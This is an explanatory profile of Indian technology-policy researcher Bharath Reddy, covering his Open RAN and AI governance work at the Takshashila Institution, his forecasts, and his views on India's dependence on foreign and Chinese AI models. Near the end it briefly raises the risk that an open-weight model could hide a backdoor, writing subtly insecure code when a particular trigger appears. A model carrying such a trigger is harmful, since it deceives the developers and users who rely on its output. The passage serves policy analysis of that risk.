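# Bharath Reddy: career, research and views on AI governance at the Takshashila Institution

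## Who is Bharath Reddy, and how did he move from telecom engineering to technology policy?

Bharath Reddy is an Indian technology-policy researcher and former telecommunications engineer. He is an Associate Fellow with the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme at the Takshashila Institution, an independent centre for public policy research and education in Bengaluru. According to his current Takshashila profile, he works on AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications, all in relation to India's national interests. AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use AI.

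Readers interested in AI governance are most likely to come across Bharath Reddy in debates about who controls the inputs to AI and what a country can do when most of them belong to others. He writes about these questions from India, often with colleagues, and also teaches about them.

### From base stations to a policy school

Reddy has a bachelor's degree in engineering, according to a second Takshashila Institution page titled *Bharath Reddy*. He then spent 12 years building software for 4G LTE base stations. LTE (Long-Term Evolution) is the radio standard behind most 4G mobile networks, and a base station is the equipment at a mobile mast that connects nearby phones to the operator's network.

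Much of this is a software problem. Phones in the same area share a limited band of radio spectrum, so an LTE base station has to divide it among them about a thousand times a second. The station also encrypts radio traffic and, when a user moves out of range, transfers the connection to a neighbouring station without dropping the call.

According to his author page at the magazine India's World, Reddy did his engineering work at "two leading Indian telecom firms". Public sources do not show which firms these were, which university he attended, when he joined Takshashila or why he left engineering.

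The only visible step between Reddy's two careers is Takshashila's Graduate Certificate in Public Policy, a 12-week online programme for working professionals. He took the course and now manages its technology and policy version. By 20 December 2022 he was also one of nine co-authors of a Takshashila working draft, *An Open Tech Strategy for India* (Gupta, Gargeyas and colleagues, 2022). The group ran the draft like an open-source project and invited anyone to contribute through GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, so his co-authorship doesn't show that he was on the institution's staff by then.

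Reddy's former field, telecom engineering, and his current one, technology policy, overlap most clearly in Open RAN. A mobile operator's base stations make up its radio access network, or RAN. Traditionally, one vendor supplies a station's radio, processing hardware and software as a matched set, so an operator who wants to change one part may have to change the rest. Open RAN is an effort to standardise the connections between the parts so that operators can buy them from different suppliers. Governments care because few companies make the equipment, and some governments do not trust all of those companies. Reddy was a guest on *What is Open RAN?* (2023), an episode of Takshashila's daily podcast, All Things Policy. He and the host, Bharat Sharma, discussed why the idea had become attractive, how the technology interacts with geopolitics and what was holding up its deployment.

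Different organisations gave Reddy different job titles at about the same time. The Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI) at the University of Pennsylvania published an essay of his in February 2024, and its author page for him, *Bharath Reddy*, describes him as a researcher in the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme. In July 2024 an older Takshashila Institution profile, also titled *Bharath Reddy*, still introduced him as programme manager for the certificate. Takshashila was calling him an Associate Fellow by October 2024 and still did so at the start of December 2026.

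Reddy seems to have managed the course and done research side by side for some years. The July 2024 profile, which gave his title as "Programme Manager", already listed four co-authored policy documents. His newer title, Associate Fellow, puts the research first, but in April 2025, well after the change of title, Takshashila gave him both that role and the role of manager of the certificate.

### The Takshashila Institution and its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme

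Takshashila grew out of a blog called Indian National Interest. According to the institution's *Milestones*, a group of writers with day jobs, many using pseudonyms, set up the blog to discuss foreign affairs and public policy. In April 2007 they added an online magazine, *Pragati*. Nitin Pai, now the institution's director, and six others founded Takshashila in mid-2009 as a think tank that would work mainly over the internet. It began teaching a little later, after the founders decided that training professionals was the best way to improve public debate. Bengaluru was narrowly chosen over Goa for the headquarters. The institution is named after the ancient city of Takshashila, a famous centre of learning.

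The Takshashila Institution describes itself as non-partisan and non-profit, but its founding values include liberty, open markets and a plural society. The code of conduct in its *Welcome to Takshashila* requires everyone associated with it to "put India's national interest first" and to keep their personal opinions distinct from the institution's. The second rule matters when reading Reddy's work, because some of it appears under his name alone, some under five or six names, and some under the institution's name.

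The Takshashila Institution's High-Tech Geopolitics Programme studies technology and international politics from the standpoint of India's national interest. According to the institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* page, states now compete for an advantage in AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, telecommunications and cybersecurity, and India has to build up its own abilities while the larger powers compete. Pranay Kotasthane, Takshashila's deputy director, chairs the programme. He co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, a book on the geopolitics of semiconductors, with Abhiram Manchi. The team page lists fourteen people, including Reddy, and several of them work mostly on other subjects, such as military technology and outer space.

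The five focus areas are AI, semiconductors, strategic minerals such as rare earths, advanced computing (including quantum machines) and open technology, which covers open-source software and hardware as well as open data and standards. Reddy's interests span at least two of them. One recurring term in his field, strategic autonomy, comes from the open technology work. It means a country's ability to make its own choices without being constrained by dependence on another. *An Open Tech Strategy for India* puts it first among the things open-source technology could help India achieve, ahead of economic growth.

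The programme studies AI by dividing the technology into stages and asking what India needs at each one. The Takshashila Institution's *A Pathway to AI Governance* (2023), by researchers from the programme, divides the AI supply chain into data, computation, models and applications. It observes that global governance efforts concentrate on ethics and safety, and argues for considering the national interest as well. This adds questions an ethics code would tend to leave out, such as whether a handful of companies dominate the market.

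Compute, in the strict sense, is a measure of how many calculations a processor can perform, but policy writers mostly use the word for the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank with a centre in India, also includes software, describing compute as a stack with graphics processors at the bottom, then data centres, then programmers' development tools. A government that buys chips but neglects the other layers may end up with hardware that few people can use well.

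An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run using its released parameters, the numbers that training produces. Its developer may still keep the training data private. In April 2025, the technology-policy news site MediaNama asked Reddy about the Indian government's investment in Sarvam AI, a domestic model developer. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Bharath Reddy quoted in MediaNama* (2025), he said that a fully open-source model, under the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), lets outsiders inspect the code and data and recreate the model. He accepted this stricter definition but added that open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek "can significantly broaden usage and reduce barriers."

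### What an associate fellow does

Reddy's post combines research and public commentary with a fair amount of teaching. He manages and co-teaches the technology and policy certificate and co-teaches a shorter course on AI.

The certificate is the larger commitment. The forty-fifth cohort ran from 5 September to 28 November 2026, with Saturday classes and a weekly load of seven to ten hours. The Takshashila Institution's *Graduate Certificate in Public Policy* page lists a fee of ₹42,000 plus tax and only one entry requirement, an undergraduate degree in any field. The first five weeks cover general policy analysis, economic reasoning and writing. The remaining seven cover technology, with units on how AI spreads through an economy, AI and national power, and the ethics of building products.

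One module covers information economics, which explains why digital markets behave differently from markets in ordinary goods. Students learn about network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people join it, and lock-in, where customers stay with a supplier they would otherwise leave because switching is too difficult or expensive. These ideas also apply to whether a country can change its AI supplier. Late in the course, students meet for three days near Bengaluru to work through a current policy problem and defend a position on it. Recent cohorts have worked on topics including AI governance, semiconductor strategy and rare-earth security.

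Takshashila aims the course partly at engineers who feel pressure to "ship first and ask questions later". Reddy, who had roughly the same background, is one of fourteen faculty members, alongside Pai and Kotasthane.

The second course, *Politics and Policy of AI*, is shorter and has a smaller faculty of five, including the same three people. It assumes no technical knowledge. In the four-week version described on the Takshashila Institution's course page, students first learn how AI developed from expert systems, which follow rules that people write, to deep learning, in which a system learns patterns from data. They then study the technology's failures and inflated claims about it, followed by jobs and inequality, copyright, the concentration of market power, and competition between the United States and China. The syllabus also mentions risks from superintelligence, meaning AI that far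 exceeds human ability, within a module on geopolitics. Takshashila has scheduled the next run for 24 April to 22 May 2027, extended it to five weeks, and added India's pathway to AI diffusion, which is one of Reddy's research subjects.

### Where his work appears

Reddy writes for general readers as well as specialists. According to his profile, he has written for the Indian dailies *The Hindu*, *Indian Express* and *Deccan Herald*, and for *Economic and Political Weekly*, an Indian journal of scholarship and commentary. Abroad, he has written for *The Strategist*, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), and for CASI.

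In *Nurturing open source is in our national interest*, an article he wrote alone for the *Deccan Herald*, Reddy claims that free and open-source software underpins over 85 per cent of the Indian internet. He argues that the market does not pay people enough to keep developing and maintaining this software, so India needs a deliberate strategy to support it. This is a standard market-failure argument, since everyone can use the software without paying.

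In *Building the Yard*, a CASI essay published on 26 February 2024, Reddy (2024) raises a similar worry about AI. He warns that its benefits may not arrive if its building blocks stay with a few dominant companies "or the countries in which they are located". He adds that India's priorities for adopting AI can be quite different from those of other countries.

He also appears regularly on All Things Policy. Besides the Open RAN episode, he discussed where India stands in AI innovation with Shailesh Chitnis in *Rebooting AI in India*. In a later episode, *Analysing India's AI Ecosystem*, he and his colleague Anwesha Sen discussed ideas from the AI Impact Summit. The programme notes for that episode spell his first name "Bharat", so a search for "Bharath" may miss it. Other outlets have hosted him on subjects closer to telecoms. The Takshashila Institution's *Bharath Reddy appeared on State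 of the Economy podcast* records a conversation about regulating "over-the-top" apps, the internet-based messaging and video services that compete with telecom and broadcasting companies.

The best-known publication to quote him is probably *The Economist*. Takshashila announced the quotation in an October 2024 notice, *Bharath Reddy quoted in The Economist on India's unique opportunity*, which gives the subject as India's chance to lead in AI. The notice links to the article but doesn't include his words.

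## What has he researched at Takshashila, and with whom?

Reddy's research moved from open technology and telecoms to AI in late 2023. The Takshashila Institution lists nine pieces of his research, dated December 2022 to May 2025. The first four cover open technology, mobile operating systems, Open RAN and internet messaging apps, and four of the other five are about AI. He wrote only two of the nine alone, the Open RAN paper and a position paper on developing an Indian mobile operating system, so he made most of the arguments below with co-authors.

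### Open technology

Takshashila published *An Open Tech Strategy for India* on 23 December 2022 and revised it in February 2023. Its nine authors include Reddy, Kotasthane, Nitin Pai and the software developer Kailash Nadh. The strategy's current web page lists only Pai and Kotasthane as authors, but the document lists all nine.

Gupta and colleagues begin by noting that Indian developers use a great deal of open-source software but contribute very little to it. Their main remedy is to change government purchasing. Existing policy asked departments to consider open-source software, but the group wanted to require it for all software bought with taxpayers' money unless no adequate open-source product existed. The government buys so much software that this rule would give large IT companies a reason to build up open-source skills.

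They also proposed recurring grants to the small communities that maintain the projects government systems depend on, whether Indian or foreign. Suppliers would have to provide a software bill of materials, which lists a product's open-source components, so that buyers could tell when one had lost its maintainers.

The group wanted the government to do less on state-run digital platforms. In their income tax example, the state would keep the core database and publish an open interface to it, and companies would compete to build the filing software, perhaps in more languages or with tax planning included.

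The hardware proposals concentrate on chips, where two or three companies dominate each segment of the supply chain. The group wanted India to fund open-source chip-design tools, because start-ups can't afford the commercial ones. They also wanted the government's Semiconductor Laboratory in Chandigarh to release its process design kit, the files that describe what a particular factory can make. The kit is for a decades-old 180-nanometre process, so releasing it would help start-ups learn and build prototypes but do little to meet India's need for advanced chips.

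The revised draft includes the criticism it received, some of it from its own authors. Rushabh Mehta complained that the first version added nothing new and wanted governments to publish standards and keep registries instead of running entire platforms. Nadh pointed out that it left out cloud services, which governments increasingly rent instead of installing software themselves. The revision addresses both points. It also keeps a proposed national open-source office. An outside commenter, Akshay S Dinesh, had warned that a similar centre in Kerala had been counterproductive and asked for a case study first, but the draft doesn't include one.

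### Open RAN

Reddy's own paper on mobile networks followed in September 2023. *Open RAN* (Reddy, 2023) explains how the approach splits a base station into parts. A radio unit sends and amplifies signals, a distributed unit manages traffic, a centralised unit handles tasks such as authentication, and software controllers manage spectrum and interference. Only the radio unit has to be at the mast. The distributed and centralised units can run on ordinary servers up to 20 kilometres away, and one of the controllers can be up to 200 kilometres away.

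Mobile operators started the effort. Governments became interested after many of them, including India's, banned or restricted the Chinese vendors Huawei and ZTE, which left even fewer sellers in the market.

Reddy doubted that Open RAN would soon deliver what governments hoped for. Making parts from different companies work together is difficult, so operators often buy a complete Open RAN system from one vendor, which defeats the purpose. The five largest vendors' combined market share fell by less than one percentage point between 2021 and 2022. India's two biggest operators, Jio and Airtel, had mostly chosen conventional equipment for 5G. Security could also get worse at first, because more interfaces and suppliers give attackers more targets.

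Reddy recommended that India train regulators and operators, and that it carry out the Open RAN pilots it had agreed with the United States, using subsidies that favour networks with several vendors. His third, more unusual recommendation was to replace India's blanket restrictions on Chinese equipment with bans on specific components. Operators could then buy cheap Chinese radio units, which do relatively simple work, and get the centralised units and controllers from suppliers that India trusts. He argued that this would turn a critical security vulnerability into an economic dependence that India could manage, and make internet access cheaper for consumers.

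The argument relies on the radio unit staying simple, which isn't guaranteed. Reddy reports in the same paper that Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE favour a standard that puts more functions into the radio unit. If they prevail, the part he considers safest to buy from China becomes more capable and harder to inspect.

He has also written about Open RAN and digital public infrastructure for *The Strategist*, so both of his early subjects reached readers outside India.

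### The AI supply chain

In November 2023, two months after the Open RAN paper, Takshashila published *A Pathway to AI Governance*, which extended these concerns about suppliers to AI. Reddy wrote it with Pai, Rijesh Panicker, Satya Sahu and Sridhar Krishna. A second version came out in June 2024.

The group's four stages build on one another, with data and computation going into a model and applications running on it. A company that controls more than one stage is vertically integrated and can hinder rivals that depend on it. For example, a cloud provider may charge customers high fees to move their data elsewhere while competing with them in models and applications.

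The authors describe three degrees of integration:

- **Full:** Google has its own chips, cloud service, proprietary data and models, and it puts the models into products that people already use.
- **Partial:** Some stages are tightly coupled. When the group wrote, OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud and offered them exclusively through it.
- **None:** Data, computation and models come from separate organisations without close partnerships. Academics and open-source developers often prefer this arrangement.

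The example for the last of these is weak. The authors cite Nvidia's deals to offer its AI supercomputer through Oracle, Google and Microsoft. But they also say Nvidia has a near-monopoly in graphics processors, so a customer who can use its chips through three clouds still depends on Nvidia.

Five values are supposed to guide policy at every stage. *Human flourishing* means using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them, and to help a weak state provide better services. This draws on the economists Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, who argue that governments struggle most with tasks that combine many transactions, official discretion, high stakes and secrecy. Tax collection is the standard example. AI could reduce the burden of handling the transactions and exercising discretion. *Democracy* covers surveillance, bias and disinformation. A *stable global order* requires diverse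 suppliers and a military balance that doesn't tilt too far towards an adversary. *Competition* is meant to keep entry open at each stage, and *planetary sustainability* concerns the energy and water that large models consume.

The group then sets out what it wants at each stage. For data, it wants a marketplace in which individuals own the data they generate and decide who may use it. It bases this on India's Account Aggregator system, which lets people consent to sharing their financial records between institutions. The group concedes that the system's design suits using AI models but not training them. This is a large gap, because big companies get much of their advantage from training on their stores of private data. The group's proposal to release public datasets, such as the archives of India's state broadcasters, would help more directly.

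For computation, the authors want competing cloud providers, investment in domestic hardware, and some computing resources under national control. For models, they want a market with options ranging from fully proprietary to fully open, and regular public grants for important open-source projects. *An Open Tech Strategy for India* proposed the same grant scheme, including funding for foreign projects. For applications, they recommend stricter rules for riskier uses, similar to a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They say little about existential risk, which they regard as a distraction from market power.

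The paper's main weakness is that the authors acknowledge conflicts between its values without ranking them. National computing clusters, for example, may serve strategic autonomy but use a lot of electricity. Even so, Reddy has kept using the four-stage scheme. The opening of his own February 2024 CASI essay closely follows the paper's summary, so the two shouldn't count as independent statements of the argument.

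### A procedure for new technologies

Reddy's next long paper, *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies* (2025), addresses how a government should choose between competing aims. He wrote it with Shambhavi Naik, who is Takshashila's head of research and chairs its biology programme. The paper adapts an eight-step method from the policy scholar Eugene Bardach, and many of its examples come from gene editing.

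Bardach's method begins with defining the problem, but Reddy and Naik begin with the technology's costs, supply chain, maturity and likely effects. The change makes sense for a technology whose problems nobody can yet define well. The analyst next identifies the people the technology affects, confronts the moral dilemmas and narrows down the government's objectives. After that, the analyst takes the familiar steps of listing the options, projecting their outcomes, weighing the trade-offs and explaining the choice to the public.

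The authors want rules to tighten as a technology matures, because strict regulation can stifle it early on, when its risks are uncertain, while later there is better evidence and more people are exposed. This works less well for a technology that could do serious harm before it reaches the market. For that problem, the framework offers general guidance, which is to estimate how likely and how bad a harm would be and deal with the most pressing concerns first.

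Reddy and Naik are also wary of calling everything strategic. Officials and companies both gain from labelling their projects as national security, and few people have a reason to remove the label. The two recommend asking whether a technology is important, whether private firms would neglect its wider effects, and whether those effects set countries against one another. These questions are a useful check for researchers whose institution puts the national interest first. Reddy and Naik also wrote a paper on governing AI in Indian healthcare, published in May 2025.

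### The State of AI Governance reports

The annual reports review what governments have done rather than recommend what they should do. *State of AI Governance, 2024* (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) compared the United States, the European Union, China and India. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in February 2026. Each title refers to the year under review, not the year of publication.

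Both groups scored each of the four from 0 to 10 on five criteria: transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal well-being, and the state's capacity to govern. They listed the laws and programmes behind each score. In the first report, for example, the United States scored below the EU on transparency partly because President Trump had revoked an order that required developers of large models to disclose information to the government.

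The scores summarise informed opinion. Both groups admit to "some subjectivity", but neither explains what separates a 6 from a 7, so another team couldn't reproduce the numbers. A high score doesn't always mean good governance either, because states earn points on the geopolitical criterion for denying others access to AI's building blocks as well as for securing their own.

The first report also scored eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The second dropped those scores because the companies' approaches varied too much to measure. That was sensible, but the same objection seems to apply to comparing China's system of government with India's.

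Both reports wrongly state that the US and the EU declined to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The US and the UK declined, as the first report notes on a later page.

The most testable part of the series is the 11 predictions that Reddy and colleagues made in April 2025, each with a confidence level. Goswami and colleagues graded them ten months later. One prediction is about the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule of January 2025 that set tiers of access to advanced AI chips.

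| Prediction | Original confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Computing-power thresholds in AI rules will lose their relevance | High | Partly accurate |
| Investment in sovereign cloud infrastructure will rise | High | Accurate |
| China and the EU will keep promoting open models | High | Accurate |
| India's subsidised compute will go underused | High | Not accurate |
| Governments will put innovation ahead of accountability | Moderate | Accurate |
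| US chip restrictions on China will not escalate | Moderate | Partly accurate |
| US federal rules on AI safety and bias will weaken | Moderate | Accurate |
| Some companies will withhold AI products from the EU | Moderate | Accurate |
| The AI Diffusion Framework will not stop state-of-the-art Chinese models | Moderate | Partly accurate |
| India will focus on content it considers harmful | Moderate | Accurate |
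| Companies will create "Chief Responsible AI Officer" posts | Moderate | Partly accurate |

Six predictions held, four partly held and one failed, which is a respectable record. But the forecasters largely graded their own predictions, since four of the six also wrote the review and a fifth, Panicker, gave feedback on it. Some grades look generous. The EU's computing threshold is still in the law. The new corporate post "has not become very popular", according to the review. The US government rescinded the AI Diffusion Framework in May 2025, before it took effect, so nobody could observe whether it would have stopped anything.

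High-confidence predictions were also no more accurate than moderate-confidence ones. Two of the four high-confidence predictions held, compared with four of the seven moderate ones, and the only prediction that failed was a high-confidence one. (The review lists the prediction about chip restrictions as "High", though its original rating was "Moderate".) Eleven predictions are too few to prove much about the group's judgement.

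The failure concerned the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that subsidises computing for start-ups and researchers. The group had expected too few eligible users and too much bureaucracy. But according to the review, the mission offers 38,000 graphics processors and has allocated more than ₹1,200 crore (12 billion rupees), about a quarter of its five-year compute budget, to over 300 users. The authors deserve credit for recording that they were clearly wrong. However, these figures measure how much computing the government has allocated, and reserved processors can still sit idle.

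The second group made 15 predictions for 2026 and had high confidence in nine. Several were hard to get wrong, such as the prediction that companies and some member states would keep pressing the EU to weaken its AI Act.

The group's prediction that Chinese labs would continue to lead in open-weight models has had the clearest test so far. The labs still led as of early December 2026, though they were already ahead when the group made the prediction.

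The group was also highly confident that AI would restructure customer service, administration and entry-level IT work, and that the companies building AI models would face a profitability crisis. These two predictions are harder to grade because neither gives a figure for what would count as restructuring or a crisis. Whoever grades them will have to choose the standard afterwards.

### His collaborators

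Kotasthane co-wrote the open technology strategy with Reddy and commented on the framework Reddy wrote with Naik, both annual reports and *A Pathway to AI Governance*. The Pathway paper takes its view of geopolitics from Kotasthane's earlier writing, where he argued that trade wars are likely to be technology wars at their core and that large technology companies will move closer to their governments. The two have also podcasted together. According to Kotasthane's programme notes, he, Reddy, Aditya Ramanathan and Saurabh Todi discussed the semiconductor, telecoms and space agreements that India and the United States announced in June 2023.

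Reddy's most frequent co-authors on AI, Krishna and Panicker, are less prominent. Krishna worked with him on the Pathway paper, both annual reports and a six-author document from March 2024 on AI's impact and governance. Panicker co-wrote the Pathway paper, the first annual report and a 2023 submission on regulating internet messaging services. Nadh, from the open technology group, gave feedback on the Pathway paper.

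Reddy has written shorter commentaries with a wider range of co-authors. An older Takshashila profile lists one with Todi, one with Tannmay Kumarr Baid, and one with Panicker and Ashwin Prasad. He also introduced open technology to listeners in a podcast episode with Rohan Pai and Rahul Poruri, which has the same title as Gupta and colleagues' strategy.

The second annual report includes a recent working paper on generative AI and copyright among Takshashila's work on AI governance. The paper doesn't belong on the list of Reddy's research yet, because the report doesn't name the authors and no public source confirms that he was one of them.

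## What does he think India should do about its dependence on foreign AI?

Reddy thinks India will keep depending on foreign AI but should never rely on a single supplier. He wants the government to concentrate on open-source technology, public data and getting AI into wide use, and he doubts that India can match the leading American and Chinese models. He has held roughly this view since early 2024. At first he worried mostly about powerful companies, but in his later work he pays more attention to powerful governments.

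### Market power in the 2024 essay

In *Building the Yard*, Reddy examined the four stages of the AI supply chain and asked where an Indian company would get stuck. The title alludes to the American "small yard, high fence" policy of strictly guarding a short list of critical technologies.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 65 per cent of the global cloud market when he wrote. As in *A Pathway to AI Governance*, he worried about vertical integration rather than market share itself, so he asked competition regulators, including India's, to watch for restrictive contracts, unfair pricing and high costs for customers who want to switch.

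The chip market was even more concentrated. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, which Reddy attributed to its early start and to CUDA, the proprietary platform that developers use to program its chips. He expected alternatives to appear in the long term but saw a geopolitical risk until they did. He also wanted the government to create open datasets that represent India's whole population, because models make more mistakes about groups that rarely appear in their training data. His example was Bhashini, a government project that provides open data and translation tools for Indian languages.

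India had 16 per cent of the world's AI workforce, but more than 80 per cent of its best AI researchers moved abroad. In the essay, Reddy therefore predicted that Indian companies would struggle to build world-class models but could compete in applications, where ordinary engineering skill matters more.

The best test of this so far is Sarvam AI's 105-billion-parameter model. Sarvam trained it from scratch using computing power from the IndiaAI Mission and released the weights in March 2026. In *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, Kotasthane (2026) calls it the first Indian model of its kind at that scale. He thinks it shows that India can build models for particular needs, such as multilingual services, but says it doesn't match frontier models in scale.

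Reddy's forecast has therefore held, but Sarvam got further in two years than his essay would have led a reader to expect. It helped that the government supplied the computing, which was one of the barriers he had listed. Winning customers may be harder. By July 2026 Indian companies were increasingly switching to Chinese models to save money, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) cite in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*

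### The AI Diffusion Framework and its repeal

India depends on foreign chips, and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced ones it could buy. The framework sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain and Japan, could have bought advanced chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could have bought none. India was in the middle tier. According to Kotasthane, its cap for 2025 to 2027 was the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though a special national licence would have allowed more. India Seatrade News' *US tightens chip exports* quotes an industry association's figures for this licence, which rise from 100,000 chips for 2025 to 320,000 for 2027.

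The Trump administration dropped the rule shortly before it was due to take effect. On 20 May 2025 Reddy, Panicker, Kotasthane and Ashwin Prasad responded in a Takshashila Institution blog post, *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*. They welcomed the repeal, though they thought the caps were so far above Indian demand that India could have bought all the chips it wanted for the next few years. They were more concerned about indirect effects. Multinational companies with engineering offices in India might have had to ask permission for chips, or go without as the country neared its limit. Some would have moved their most advanced work to a top-tier country, and investment and talent would have followed.

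The four probably worried too little about the caps. The IndiaAI Mission alone now offers 38,000 processors. Processors vary in power, so the comparison is rough, but counting private data centres, India might well have approached the basic cap before the end of 2027.

They also expected controls to continue in other forms. Prasad, Reddy and Panicker repeated this in *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, published in *The Hindu* in June 2025. There were already signs of this. The US Commerce Department had just warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips and against letting Chinese companies train models on American chips in other countries' data centres. Members of Congress had introduced a Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location. The four authors opposed the bill because it would raise costs, enable surveillance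 and reduce the autonomy of countries friendly to the United States.

The forecast was right, although Washington has loosened some controls while tightening others. In January 2026 it reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. In November it moved to close another route, and the Commerce Department now requires licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) explains. Eighteen months earlier, Reddy and his co-authors had pointed to Malaysia's surging imports of computing equipment.

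Restrictions on models alarmed India most. Bhandari (2026) notes in *Build, Not Buy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to about forty organisations in April because it was so capable at cybersecurity work. None of the organisations was Indian. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026). Later that month, the Indian government said the US had promised India continued access to AI, as Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*. Pax Silica is a US-led group on AI supply chains that India joined in February 2026.

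Reddy and his colleagues warned of something like this in 2025, when they wrote that government control could split the world between countries with highly capable AI and countries left with much weaker open models. But they also said that the then newest American models were not a drastic improvement on earlier ones, a claim that now looks wrong.

Their advice on chips is harder to reconcile with their forecast. They suggested that the Indian government reconsider buying processors, since Indian companies could again get all they needed. But if access depends on American policy, buying while the trade is open seems a sensible precaution, because chips already in Indian data centres are harder to take away than permission to buy them.

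### Sovereignty as freedom of choice

"Sovereignty" was one of the most common words at India's AI summit in February 2026. Reddy's response came the next month in Takshashila Institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*. (Takshashila lists the post among his blogs, a list that also includes co-authored pieces.)

AI sovereignty is a country's control over the AI it relies on. The term can mean anything from building everything at home to keeping freedom of choice, and Reddy prefers the second meaning. He wants India to have a resilient technology ecosystem and to choose its technology according to its national interest. He thinks building every part at home may be out of reach.

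His main reason is the gap in funding. The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.2 billion to spend over five years. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $91 billion of capital investments in 2025, roughly 380 times the Mission's average yearly budget. Vertical integration makes it even harder for a newcomer to compete.

The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because Alphabet's figure covers its whole business. Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million, about a sixth of the mission's budget. That sum alone wouldn't get India a frontier model, since developers also spend heavily on experiments before the final training run, and Chinese labs seem to have saved money by training on the outputs of American models.

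Kiran Gajendra, a network architect, gives what may be a better reason in *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (ThePrint, 2026). An Indian frontier model would have to compete with the free versions of American chatbots and with Chinese models that anyone can download, and no investor wants to fund that. China's labs developed in a largely protected home market, while India's market is open.

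Reddy's alternative starts with open-source models. He accepts that they will usually lag behind the most advanced models but thinks they are good enough for most purposes. Users can also run them where they like and keep control of their data. He complains that developers struggle to find and deploy many good open models, so he wants public support for distributing models as well as building them. He also suggests a rule of "public money, public code", under which any Indian developer could build on the AI the government pays for.

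He would aim this effort at agriculture, healthcare and education, where very many people need help but can't pay much, so frontier companies have little reason to serve them. In one of his examples, a farmer photographs a diseased crop. A specialised model trained on local pests and soils identifies the problem, and a small language model explains it in the farmer's language. Getting the data is difficult because it often doesn't exist yet, and researchers would have to collect it with farmers and other experts. Government purchasing could help create a market for the product.

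Reddy is still happy for Indians to use an American frontier model where it suits the task, or an Indian one where that works better. He would be content with a frontier market in which a few companies from different countries compete, even if none is Indian. He cares more about getting AI into wide use, the subject of *Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion*, a paper he and Panicker published in September 2026.

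### Can India rely on Chinese models?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Reddy's plan depends on whether India can trust them and whether China will keep releasing them.

In *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, Reddy (2026) tested one aspect of trust by putting three politically sensitive questions to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On the company's own chat service, a question about whether the events of 4 June 1989 were a massacre got a blank reply. A question about Taiwan's status triggered a security warning, and one about criticisms of China's leaders produced state messaging. He then asked the same questions through OpenRouter, which sent them to copies of the model outside China, and got detailed answers to all three.

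Reddy inferred that the censorship is probably in the service built around the model rather than in its weights. This fits Chinese regulation, which applies to AI services offered to the public in China. He asked each question only once and called the results indicative.

Reddy's broader conclusion, that Chinese open-weight models don't seem to have censorship built in, doesn't hold for every model. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 censors some answers even when people run it on their own machines. DeepSeek's V4 Flash refused sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. But as that headline suggests, developers can remove the censorship, so the models may still be usable.

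He thinks hidden behaviour may be a bigger practical concern. A model could, for example, write subtly insecure code in response to a particular trigger. Nobody can rule this out while the training data is secret, and he did not test for it in his experiment.

He also saw an opportunity for Indian companies to host Chinese models for foreign customers who won't use Chinese servers, and thought India could become a neutral place to run models from both sides. An earlier post on his list of blogs, Takshashila Institution's *China, Meta, Manus, and the new shape of high-tech geopolitics* (2026), gives a reason for caution. It covers Beijing's order that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up, even though Manus had moved from Beijing to Singapore before the sale. Indian hosts would be safer in one respect, because Beijing can't recall weights they have already downloaded.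 But they would probably run the models on American chips, and Washington has just restricted data centres elsewhere in Asia.

In an August 2026 paper, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy consider how long China will keep giving its models away. They offer five explanations for the policy: low training costs, national prestige, a wish to undercut American labs, plentiful state-backed capital, and the demand that free models create for Chinese cloud services and equipment. They reject the common view that Chinese labs release weights because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. Alibaba has China's largest cloud infrastructure and releases the most models.

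The authors then use a causal loop diagram, a drawing of how factors strengthen or restrain one another through feedback. In one loop, free models attract developers who rent Alibaba's cloud, and the revenue pays for more free models. They argue that restrictions would make sense for Beijing only after three changes:

- **Consolidation:** The Chinese market shrinks to between five and eight large companies, few enough for the government to coordinate. This is under way.
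- **Lock-in:** Foreign developers come to rely so heavily on Chinese cloud services that leaving would be too expensive. This is at an early stage.
- **Saturation:** Open models from other countries keep American prices down without China's help. This hasn't happened yet.

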